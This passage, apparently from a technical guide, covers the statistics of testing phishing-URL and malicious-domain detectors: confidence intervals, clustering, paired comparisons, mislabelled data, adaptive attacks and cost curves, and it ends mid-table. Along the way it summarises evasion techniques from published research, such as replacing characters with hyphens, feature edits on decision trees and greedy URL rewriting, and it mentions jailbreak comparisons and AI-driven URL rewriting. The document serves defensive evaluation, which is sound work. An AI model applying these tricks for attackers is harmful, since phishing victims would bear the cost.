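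The Wilson intervals for the two actors do not overlap. If both actors had the same true rate and every URL were independent, actor 2's measured rate would exceed actor 1's by at least this much about three times in 1,000, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The size of the gap is much less certain. Actor 2's measured rate is seven times actor 1's, but a 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 2 to 22.

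A single URL can shift these results noticeably. If 4 of actor 2's 102 URLs had bypassed the detector instead of 5, the interval would be 1.5% to 9.7%. The intervals don't correct for the possibility that the detector had trained on these URLs. They also assume the URLs are independent, which is doubtful for URLs that share a domain.

### When no URL gets through

A detector's true bypass rate can be above zero even if a test finds no bypasses. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that the detector catches all *n* independent URLs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For 300 URLs and a true rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. Finding no bypasses in 300 URLs is therefore barely compatible with a true rate of 1%, at which the detector would miss 10,000 of every million such URLs.

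A quick way to find this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of URLs. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent URLs with no bypasses. (The Wilson limit in the table is slightly higher, 1.3%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

The limit is much higher if the URLs are near-copies. Suppose the 300 URLs came from six templates and the detector gave the same verdict to every URL from a template. The result would be equivalent to 0 of 6, which is compatible with a true rate of 39%.

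### Why URLs from one campaign are not independent

URLs in one campaign often share a domain, a host or a path template. A blocklist entry for a shared domain catches all of them, and a classifier gives similar scores to similar text. Variants of one seed also tend to be caught or missed together, because they imitate the same brand and differ by a few characters.

Removing exact duplicates does not solve this problem. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that the security company Cofense found that 76% of initial infection URLs in 2025 appeared only once across its customers, but 94% of those used infrastructure that had been seen before. About 71% of all the initial infection URLs were therefore new addresses on known infrastructure. Cofense sells phishing defences, so it has a commercial interest in showing that lists of known URLs are not enough.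 The attacks its customers receive may also differ from those on other organisations. As with DeepPhish's shared domains, URLs that share infrastructure do not necessarily belong to the same campaign.

Statisticians measure the similarity within groups by the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the verdict on one URL gives no information about the others in its campaign beyond the overall rate, and 1 if all the URLs in a campaign get the same verdict. With *m* URLs in each campaign, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

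design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Suppose a test has 20 campaigns with 50 URLs each, a bypass rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 URLs give as much information as about 39 independent ones (1,000/25.5). The margin of error is 1.9 percentage points if we treat the URLs as independent and 9.4 points if we account for the campaigns.

More URLs from the same campaigns barely help, but more campaigns do:

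| Campaigns | URLs in each | Total URLs | Effective sample | Margin around 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 9.4 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 3.2 points |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula against real language-model results. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, makes many versions of each school maths problem from a template, much as a tester makes variants of a seed URL. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The design effect predicted a large increase but underestimated it by 13–21%, mainly because it ignored the limited number of templates available. A version of the formula that included this limit was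 almost exact.

The correlation has to be estimated from data. It was about 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks grouped by software project. Miller also found that the effect of grouping varied widely, with allowing for groups tripling the standard error on one reading test but raising it by only 10% on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. Correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

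#### What clustering does to the DeepPhish ranking

Actor 1 had 406 of its 1,009 URLs on one domain, while actor 2's 102 URLs were spread over 19 domains. When groups differ in size, the *m* in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of URLs, so actor 1's large domain strongly influences its *m*.

If we assume ρ is 0.1 within domains, actor 1's URLs are equivalent to at most 57 independent ones and actor 2's to at most 68. Actor 1 then has the smaller effective sample, despite having ten times as many URLs. The intervals would be at least as wide as 0.1% to 7.5% for actor 1 and 1.8% to 12.9% for actor 2. They overlap for most of their length, so the evidence that actor 2 was better at evading the detector is weaker than it appeared in the first calculation.

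#### Resampling whole campaigns

A tester can also estimate the error without calculating ρ, by resampling the data. Suppose the 20 campaigns had these results:

| Passing URLs out of 50 | Number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 13 |

In total, 100 of the 1,000 URLs passed, and the correlation works out at about 0.5. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 campaigns at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
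2. Keep all 50 URLs of every campaign drawn, and calculate the bypass rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining rates range from about 2% to about 20%. The Wilson formula, which treats all 1,000 URLs as independent, gives 8.3% to 12.0%. Resampling gives a wider range because the bypass rate depends heavily on two campaigns. It averages about 3% in draws that leave out both and about 17% in draws that include each of them twice.

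Resampling works poorly with only a few campaigns. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. When all the programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu did better by estimating the correlation from separate earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. A tester with only five campaigns could do the same, using an older, larger test to estimate the correlation.

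The right unit to resample depends on the intended conclusion. Sabir and colleagues' 30,000 test URLs imitated at most 100 brands. A tester can resample URLs within each brand to estimate how a detector handles those brands, but should resample whole brands to estimate how it would handle others. In the second case, even a correlation of 0.2 within brands would reduce the 30,000 URLs to an effective sample of about 490. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions. Testers should likewise report the number of URLs and the number of groups with a bypass rate, as in "10%, from 1,000 URLs in 20 campaigns".

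### Comparing two detectors on the same URLs

A confidence interval for the difference between two rates is useful only if both measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method's result for each request was chosen from 392 responses, while the second's came from a single response. No interval around the 58-point gap would correct for that difference. Comparing a per-seed bypass rate with a per-variant rate is the same mistake.

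If the formulas and false-alarm rates match, the tester should run both detectors on the same URLs and compare their verdicts URL by URL. Some URLs are hard for both detectors, and a paired comparison keeps this shared difficulty from adding noise to the difference. Suppose two detectors have these results on 1,000 independent URLs:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
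| A catches | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

A's bypass rate is 10% and B's is 8%. If we knew only those two rates, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so A might be the better detector. The paired interval uses the 60 URLs on which the detectors disagree:

standard error = √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] ÷ *n*

Here *b* = 40 is the number of URLs that only A missed, and *c* = 20 is the number that only B missed. The standard error is 0.77 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points in B's favour. If the detectors were equally good, the 60 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 only about 1% of the time.

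Readers can do this calculation only if the tester publishes the verdict on each URL, or at least the four counts in the table.

Campaigns also matter when comparing two detectors. If all 40 URLs that only A missed came from one campaign, and all 20 that only B missed came from another, the test would contain only two independent disagreements, one in each direction, and so no evidence that either detector is better. Miller gives a formula for paired differences in grouped data, and a tester can also resample whole campaigns and recalculate the difference each time. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard paired intervals were too narrow for small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a stated starting assumption about the rates.

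### Many comparisons

A test with five attacker groups and four techniques allows 20 comparisons between two detectors. If the detectors were equally good in every comparison, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one comparison having a p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. Yuan and colleagues' 18 detectors and 12 attacks make 216 combinations. If no attack had any effect, about 11 of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

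The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, even when the comparisons overlap or share URLs, but it also makes real differences easier to miss. In the example above, B's advantage over A has a p-value of about 0.01, so it would count as a single planned comparison but not as one of 20.

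The tester can partly avoid this drawback by choosing one main comparison before running the test and treating the others as tentative until checked on new URLs. With many detectors, the tester can also start with a single test of whether any of them differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test for models that answered the same questions. With two models, it gives the same result as a paired test. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that produces intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons from a table of results for each test item.

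### Variation between training runs

Two detectors with the same design can give different verdicts because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the selection of training data. This variation matters when claiming that one design is more robust than another, but not when a buyer is testing one finished product.

Correa Bahnsen gives the spread between training runs for two detectors. The URL detector caught an average of 98.93% of phishing URLs in three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. If each run used a third of the million phishing URLs for testing, the random choice of test URLs alone would produce about that much variation. The second detector, which looked for malicious web certificates, caught an average of 83.20% in five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.29 points. If each test used 1,000 of the only 5,000 phishing certificates, chance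 would explain about 1.2 points, so most of the spread probably came from differences in training.

Neither result shows how much the bypass rate on adversarial URLs would vary. It could vary more, since many of those URLs may score close to the threshold. One of Yuan and colleagues' detectors had a standard deviation of 17 points under attack.

Testing on more URLs does not reduce the error caused by variation between training runs. Suppose the bypass rate for each of two designs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one training run per design, the difference between their bypass rates has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a measured gap of 3 points is weak evidence that the designs differ. Reducing that standard deviation to 1 point would require averaging 32 runs of each design.

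A detector built on a language model may also give different verdicts on the same URL from one query to the next. In such cases, Miller advises repeating each question several times, averaging the answers, and counting the average as one observation. Counting ten verdicts on one URL as ten URLs would make the interval too narrow.

### Mislabelled test URLs

Some URLs in a malicious test set are in fact harmless. If a detector correctly passes one, the tester will count it as a bypass. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how wrong labels distort an attack's success rate. A version for URLs is

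measured rate = (1 − *e*) × *b* + *e* × *h*

where *b* is the true bypass rate, *e* is the share of test URLs that are harmless, and *h* is the share of those harmless URLs that the detector passes. Suppose *e* is 2% and *h* is close to 100%. A true bypass rate of 1% becomes a measured rate of 3%, while a true rate of 40% becomes 41%. Wrong labels therefore do most damage when the detector is good. A larger test set only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

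Wrong labels can also make bypass rates differ between attacker groups whose true rates are the same. If the true rate is 2% for two groups, but 3% of the URLs labeled malicious in one group are harmless, the measured rates will be 2% and about 5%. Overall label accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy on two AI systems can report attack success rates of 60% and 46% when both true rates are 50%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

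#### Labels from scanning engines

Many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal and call a URL malicious if enough of its engines flag it. In *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 95 engines on 1.577 billion URLs and found that earlier studies had set this threshold anywhere from one engine to ten or more, with no principled reason for the choice. The labels also change over time, and the engines were most accurate about five days after a URL first appeared.

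Agreement between engines is weaker evidence than it looks. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, set up 36 phishing sites, half imitating PayPal and half imitating the US tax authority. Only 15 of 68 engines flagged any of them, and the best flagged 26. Three engines flagged exactly the same 26 sites, which suggests that some companies copy each other's lists. A rule that requires three engines to agree might therefore depend on one company's judgement.

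Labelling by engine also leaves out the phishing URLs that engines miss, which are often the ones a robustness test most needs. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) collected suspected phishing URLs from social media posts and reports that 2,635 of them, or 7.44%, were phishing sites that VirusTotal had missed. These made up 7.6% of the final phishing set. If a new detector missed 1% of the URLs that VirusTotal flagged and half of those VirusTotal missed, its bypass rate would be 1% on a test set labelled by VirusTotal and 4.7% on the full phishing set.

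Expert labelling has a similar weakness. Choo and colleagues asked five experts to label 3,800 URLs, with two experts checking each one. The experts could settle on a label for only 773. The rest had no clear signs either way, or the experts disagreed about them. A test set made from the 773 would probably be easier than real traffic, because it would contain only URLs with a clear answer.

A statistical correction can help if the tester knows how often the labels are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that allows for a judge's mistakes when checking whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. In simulations, the test kept the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system below 5% even with a very unreliable judge. But as the judge got worse, the test failed to approve more safe systems.

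Checking every passing URL by hand is often practical when a detector has a low bypass rate. If two of the seven passing URLs from DeepPhish's actor 1 turned out to be harmless, that actor's rate would fall from 0.69% to 0.50%.

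## Testing against attackers who adapt to the detector

A confidence interval gives a range for the bypass rate on URLs from the same source as the test set. It does not account for an attacker who switches to another kind of URL after seeing one kind fail.

Suppose a tester makes one variant of each of 100 URLs that the detector catches, and 10 of the variants pass. An attacker who can make the same changes could send the same variants and get the same 10 through. The attacker could also try other variants of the 90 URLs whose first variants failed, and any success would add to the 10. Apart from sampling error, a static test therefore gives a lower bound on the bypass rate that an attacker with the same URLs, permitted changes and knowledge could achieve. Real attackers may achieve less because they may never try those changes.

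### How far a static test can fall short

Some of the clearest measurements come from research on domains, not whole URLs. Malware on an infected computer has to contact its operator, and defenders could easily block a fixed address. Some malware therefore uses a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces a long list of random-looking domains. The operator registers a few, and the malware tries the domains in turn until one works. Defenders train classifiers to recognise these domains from their text.

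Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, attacked such a classifier in many ways. In one attack, MaskDGA, the attacker trains a substitute detector and swaps characters in each malicious domain to fool it. The altered domains may then get past the real detector too. Drichel and colleagues tested a published collection of MaskDGA domains, which is a static set, and also ran the character-swapping method directly on their own detector. They did both before and after adversarial training:

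| Share of MaskDGA domains missed | Original detector | After training on adversarial domains | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published static set | 78% | 30% | 48% |
| Same method, run on the detector under test | 99% | 66% | 77% |

(Joint training also used altered versions of the numbers the detector uses to represent each character.) On the static set, training on adversarial domains reduced the bypass rate to 30%, but a fresh attack still got 66% of domains through. The fresh attack had full access to the detector, so part of the gap comes from the attacker's better knowledge of it. The attacks in the two rows may also have started from different malicious domains.

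A static set can also be easy because its makers designed it to beat a different detector. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) tested two attacks that had beaten detectors trained on popular or working domains. Drichel and colleagues found that detectors trained on failed lookups instead caught more than 99% of the altered domains. They concluded only that an attacker would need data on failed lookups to do better, not that these detectors were more robust in general. Later, 74% of the domains in one of the two sets, DeceptionDGA, got past the original detector in the table above, which had also been trained on failed lookups.

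### Steps of an adaptive test

1. State what the attacker knows, can change and can see.
2. Build attacks for this particular detector.
3. Set a limit on the number of queries, and record whether each query returns a score, a verdict or nothing.
4. Check that the attack works on an undefended detector and that its URLs are usable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after every defensive change.

The threat model in *MemoPhishAgent* illustrates the first step. The attacker understands common detection strategies and can adjust pages to evade them, but cannot tamper with the detection system or alter the agent's memory. A tester would still have to decide how many pages the attacker may submit and what response the attacker gets.

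For the second step, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe a procedure in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They read a defence's paper and code, list reasons it might fail, build the simplest attack that would exploit one of them, and revise the attack after each failure. They warn that many attacks fail because they maximise a poor proxy for success. In a URL test, an attack that only lowers the classifier's score may not get past the blocklist in front of it.

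The fourth step matters because a weak attack and a robust detector both produce a low bypass rate. Drichel and colleagues used one attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter the detector's verdict. When they converted its output into valid domains by two of their methods, the original detector missed only 9% and 12% of the results. These domains differed from the originals by less than one character on average. After joint training, the detector missed 14% and 13%. These low rates are not evidence that the training worked, because the attack was already weak against the original detector.

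Some defences also block one method of finding a detector's errors without removing the errors themselves. Many attacks follow gradients, the rates at which a detector's score changes as each part of its input changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and got around seven whose apparent strength came from making gradients useless. A tester can check for this by adding an attack that uses only scores or verdicts, and by trying adversarial URLs that beat the detector before the defence was added.

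### Training against a guessed attack

In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) simulated an attacker and a defender who both adapt. Their detector was a decision tree, which classifies a website through a series of yes-or-no tests on 124 features of the site and its URL. They collected 17,091 malicious sites over 40 days and used four times as many legitimate ones. The tree missed 0.79% of the malicious sites and flagged 0.14% of the legitimate ones.

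The attacker has a copy of the decision tree. The first attack method starts from the last question before the "malicious" verdict and changes the feature that question tests. In the paper's example, a feature has the value 5, and the tree flags the site because the value is at most 7. An earlier question requires the value to be at most 13, so the method picks a number between 7 and 13, such as 8, and the site moves to a branch that ends in "harmless". The second method compares the site with every path that ends in "harmless" and starts with the one that needs the fewest changes. The first method raised the share of malicious sites missed to 87.6%, changing about seven features on average, and the second raised it to 89.1%, changing about six.

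Xu and colleagues ruled out changes that would disable the attack, such as removing every script from a site that needs one. But they edited feature values rather than actual websites. A real attacker might succeed less often, because it could be difficult to build a site with exactly the chosen download time and number of network packets.

The defender responds by attacking its own data in eight rounds and training a new tree after each. The combined detector flags a site if the original tree flags it or if most of the nine trees do. In the "parallel" scheme, the defender goes back to the original data and original tree in every round. In the "full" scheme, each round draws on the earlier ones. After one round of attack, the combined detector missed these shares of malicious sites:

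| Defender trained against | Attacker used | Missed, parallel scheme | Missed, full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | Method 1 | 7.97% | 3.68% |
| Method 1 | Method 2 | 74.50% | 59.68% |
| Method 2 | Method 1 | 80.68% | 48.16% |
| Method 2 | Method 2 | 9.75% | 4.40% |

The defence works well if the defender has guessed the attack method and badly otherwise, partly because the two methods tend to change different features. The first often changes the URL's length and the number of links on the page, while the second often changes the number of special characters. None of these tests included a detector trained against both methods at once.

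Even the low rates come from attacks on the original tree or, in tests with more rounds, on trees that the attacker has retrained, rather than on the defender's retrained detector. An attacker with copies of the defender's nine trees could look for values that pass the original tree and at least four of the eight new ones. The 3.68% is therefore a lower bound on the success of an attacker who knows about the retraining.

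With parallel training and a correct guess of method 1, the false-alarm rate was 0.39% without an attack and 3.62% with one. The attack leaves legitimate sites unchanged, so the same nine trees should flag as many of them with the attack as without it. Something else may have differed between the two tests.

### Rerunning the same attack

The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Featureless Deep Learning Malicious URLs Detection* (Rasheed, Khan and colleagues, 2021) needs no copy of the detector, but it does need to see scores. It works in three stages:

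1. Delete each part of a malicious URL in turn and record how far the detector's "malicious" score falls.
2. Do the same with harmless URLs to find the parts that make them look harmless.
3. Replace the most incriminating part with a harmless-looking one, then the next, until the verdict changes.

The attack is "greedy" because it picks the most promising replacement at each stage without reconsidering earlier ones. It can replace a whole path or query, but it changes the domain one character at a time because the attacker needs an unregistered domain.

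Rasheed and colleagues trained three neural networks on 450,176 URLs, 23% of them malicious. One network used characters, one used words, and one used both, with the same design as URLNet. With up to five character changes in the domain, the attack reduced the combined network's accuracy by 56.3% and the character network's by 60.1%. The paper gives the word network's reduction as 67.5% in its results and 77% in its conclusion. All the adversarial URLs were malicious, so "accuracy" means the detection rate. At least 56.3% of the adversarial URLs therefore got past the combined network, whether the reduction is in percentage points or relative to the original rate.

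Rasheed and colleagues tried four random attacks, a kind of control that DeepPhish lacked. These attacks either deleted parts at random or randomly chose which parts to replace, what to replace them with, or both. All four did considerably less damage than the attack that used scoring, so the scoring stages contribute to its success.

The researchers then added the adversarial URLs to the training data, retrained the combined network and attacked it again. The full attack reduced accuracy by less than 7% on average. This is better evidence than a test that reuses old adversarial URLs, because the attack could adapt to the retrained network's scores. But the researchers had made adversarial versions of all the malicious URLs for the retraining. If these included the test URLs, the network had been trained on near-copies of the adversarial URLs used to test it.

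They also used the same attack method before and after retraining. A new attack might use words from harmless sites outside the original pool, or a hosted subdomain instead of an altered domain. URLBUG's results suggest that such changes can matter, since variants of brands left out of the retraining still evaded detection about 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate also needs checking, because the attack puts parts of harmless URLs into malicious ones, and retraining could make a network flag harmless URLs that contain those parts.

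### Looking for new weaknesses after retraining

Drichel and colleagues criticise earlier work on domain classifiers for retesting a detector only against the attack used to train it. They built 32 attacks with full access to the detector, and 19 of them got nearly 100% of domains past the original version. They then trained the detector on adversarial domains from all the attacks and attacked it again.

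The benefit of training on attacks varied. The bypass rate of one attack fell from 96% to 44%, but the rate for HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the most effective character swaps, was still 96%. To simulate an unforeseen attack, the researchers also left out one group of attacks at a time during training. HotFlip's bypass rate was 99% when they left it out, so training on it made little difference.

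They also found many hyphens in the domains that had got past the original detector. Legitimate domains in the training data contained a fair number of hyphens, while malicious ones had almost none. A simple rule, replacing about half of a domain's characters with hyphens, got 99.9% of domains through. Padding each domain to 48 characters with the letter *i* got 96.0% through. After joint training, which included neither rule, these rates fell to 40.0% and 2.4%. The researchers then looked for new patterns of this kind in the domains that got past the retrained detector and found none.

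Retraining did not reduce ordinary performance in this case. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the average detection rate on a company's network traffic rose from 69.0% to 73.3%. But robustness differed between the five training runs, even though they used the same procedure, so Drichel and colleagues advise attacking each newly trained detector to check for weaknesses particular to that run. Cyxtera's detector would also need to be attacked after its retraining against DeepPhish, for which no new bypass rate is public.

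### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If a detector has a bypass rate of 5% and its verdicts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one URL through. The chance exceeds 50% at 14 attempts and 95% at 59. Testers of other AI safeguards face the same problem, since a method that usually fails may succeed within hundreds of tries.

These figures depend on independence, which rarely holds. In each of the following invented cases, a URL picked at random has a 5% chance of passing, and an attacker who sends 20 will get one through on average. The chance of getting at least one through is very different:

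| How the 20 verdicts are related | Chance that at least one URL passes |
|---|---|
| The attacker uses one template, and the detector passes all its URLs or none | 5% |
| The attacker uses one template; half of all templates never pass, and the others pass 10% of the time | 44% |
| All verdicts are independent | 64% |
| The attacker tries each of 20 disguises once, and exactly one of them always works | 100% |

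The detector may also respond while an attacker is still trying URLs. Rasheed and colleagues recommend blocklisting the domain of every URL that the detector flags, so a phisher whose first URL is flagged would need another domain for the next attempt.

Repeated attempts can help the defender. Software that uses a domain generation algorithm often tries many domains before one works, and each lookup gives the detector another chance to catch it. If 96% of lookups evade detection and the verdicts are independent, the chance that 100 lookups all evade detection is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. False alarms also accumulate, so a monitoring system would normally wait for several flags from one computer before acting. Drichel and colleagues argue that such a system would detect most of their attacks.

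#### When one passing pattern can be used again

Two detectors could each miss 5% of the adversarial URLs in a test that uses 20 disguises equally often. The first misses a random 5% of the URLs with each disguise. The second catches every URL with 19 of the disguises and misses every URL with the other one. If an attacker sends 10,000 links, about 500 will get past the first detector. Against the second, the attacker will find the weak disguise within 20 attempts by trying each one, then reuse it to get nearly all of the links through unless the defender notices.

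The average bypass rate cannot distinguish these detectors. A tester can tell them apart by applying the pattern behind each passing URL to new seeds and domains and reporting how often it works. In the second case, one pattern would work 100% of the time. The hyphen rule is a real example, because anyone who knows it can generate as many passing domains as they like.

#### How many queries an attacker needs

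*Raze to the ground* (2023) altered the code of phishing pages without changing their appearance or function, and reports that only 30 queries were enough to severely degrade leading phishing-page detectors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), trying more candidate changes at each step improved the attack only to a limited extent, because gradients had already been used to find the most promising places to change. An attacker without gradients would have to search more blindly, so the number of attempts could matter more.

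The number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point out that the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winners may have needed fewer queries because they spent more time thinking, which a query count doesn't measure.

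### How strong an attacker to assume

Experience with earlier defences supports testing against a strong attacker. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them. Nearly all had already undergone some adaptive testing, but their designers had often reused, unchanged, an attack that had beaten another defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and no single attack would have worked against every defence. Most of these defences protected image classifiers, so the results are more useful for identifying mistakes in testing than for predicting the bypass rate for URLs.

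Drichel and colleagues borrow from cryptography the principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They also accept that it can be unreasonable to expect a detector to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it and can change domains without limit. Such an attacker will eventually produce domains that look exactly like legitimate ones, which the detector should let through. If every detector misses nearly 100% of the adversarial domains, the test cannot help a buyer choose between them.

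Apruzzese and colleagues argue that tests should reflect what attackers do in practice, which usually takes less effort than computing gradients. They obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest used tricks that phishers have known for decades. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, either in these samples or in a public database of AI incidents.

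This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent. The researchers studied pages close to the detector's threshold. A successfully optimised page might receive a confident "harmless" score and never reach the experts who review uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, although the team cannot yet prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network-intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and so adds no independent evidence.

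In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages. These detectors compare a page's appearance with known brands. The researchers examined by hand 6,000 pages that the detectors missed. Some attackers had removed the logo, changed its colour or taken out the login form. Others had imitated legitimate logos closely enough to mislead the detector. Because these detectors judge pages, the proportions of each type of failure may not apply to detectors that judge URL text.

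Real attackers may also receive less feedback than attackers in experiments. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attackers who send large numbers of queries. The detector does not respond immediately, and an attacker may not know which layer caused a failure or whether machine learning was involved. A phisher testing a browser gets more feedback, because anyone can install the browser and see whether it shows a warning. It is therefore reasonable to test a public product against, at minimum, an attacker who can see its verdicts but not its scores.

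The hyphen rule weakens the case for testing only against limited attackers. Drichel and colleagues needed full access to discover it, but using it requires no access and almost no computing power. One capable attacker could find such a rule and sell it to thousands who could not find it themselves. A tester can therefore use a full-access attack to search for patterns and then measure how well each works for an attacker without access. The second measurement better estimates the threat from ordinary phishers.

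Tests that use low-effort attacks also need to be repeated after each fix. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) tested PhishLang, a system that reads a page's source code, against 16 realistic evasions, made six patches and retested it. Retesting can show whether the patches stopped the known evasions, but checking whether they created other weaknesses requires new evasions designed for the patched version.

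### How AI-generated phishing changes the test

Language models make it easier to write many different URLs, messages and pages. An attacker can therefore make more attempts, and those attempts may be less alike, which would bring the chance that at least one succeeds closer to what it would be if the attempts were independent.

The field evidence so far shows that attackers vary their URLs, but it shows less clearly how much AI contributes to that variety. AI may have written some of the one-off URLs in Cofense's 2025 data, but a short script that adds random characters to each link would also make every URL unique. The total number of attacks is also not clearly at a record, since APWG's count for April 2023 was at least as high as its count for June 2026.

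More varied text also does little to hide infrastructure that defenders have seen before, and Cofense had seen the infrastructure behind nearly all of those one-off URLs. Suppose an attacker owns 10 domains, and a blocklist independently misses each with a probability of 5%. The chance that it misses at least one is 40%, however many URLs a language model writes for them. With 100 domains, the chance is 99.4%. A tester should therefore vary the text and the domains separately to find out which the detector depends on.

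AI could make a larger difference to attackers who adapt. The best teams in the 2021 contest relied on human expertise, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider the human time an attack takes more important than the number of queries. A language model that reads each verdict and rewrites the URL could save some of that time. To measure this, a tester can give a model the same query limit as a human attacker and compare their bypass rates on the same seeds. The report should state the model and version, its instructions and the number of rewrites allowed, because a newer model may do better against the same detector.

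## Replacing one rate with a curve over the attacker's budget

An attacker who can spend more money, time or effort can usually get more URLs past a detector. A single bypass rate applies to one budget, and testers often don't state what that budget was. Measuring the rate at every budget gives a curve.

The minimal evasion cost of a caught URL is the smallest total cost of changes that would get it past the detector. The survival curve, *S*(*B*), is the share of caught URLs whose minimal evasion cost is more than *B*. An attacker with budget *B* cannot get these through, so among URLs that the detector first caught,

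bypass rate at budget *B* = 1 − *S*(*B*)

Suppose two detectors have these invented survival curves:

| Budget | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 4 or more | 10% | 40% |

Detectors A and B would both have a bypass rate of 60% in a test at a budget of 2. But A stops twice as many URLs as B at a budget of 1, and B stops four times as many as A at a budget of 4. Which detector is better depends on the budget of the attackers the buyer will face.

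The bypass rate in this formula is both conditional and per-seed, so it leaves out URLs that the detector missed from the start.

### Putting a price on each change

The simplest measure of effort is the number of features an attacker has to change. Sabir and colleagues describe an earlier attack that got past Google's phishing-page filter by changing three to five features on average. A count like this treats every change as equally hard. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, instead give each feature its own price and add up the cost:

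*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᴬ|

Here *x*ᴬ is the attacker's original, *x* is the altered version, and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change. For example, removing a digital signature from a malicious program is easier than adding one from Microsoft. *Adversarial Sampling Attacks Against Phishing Detection* (Shirazi, Bezawada and colleagues, 2019) combines the number of features an attacker can change with the cost of each change into a "vulnerability level".

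In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) calculated survival curves for phishing-website detectors. Their dataset describes 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing, using 30 features. Each feature is −1 if it suggests phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it suggests a legitimate site. The attacker can only raise these values, which corresponds to removing suspicious signs.

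The prices reflect how long a change takes. One unit stands for a change that the attacker can make within a day, and four units for one that takes weeks:

| Type of feature | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
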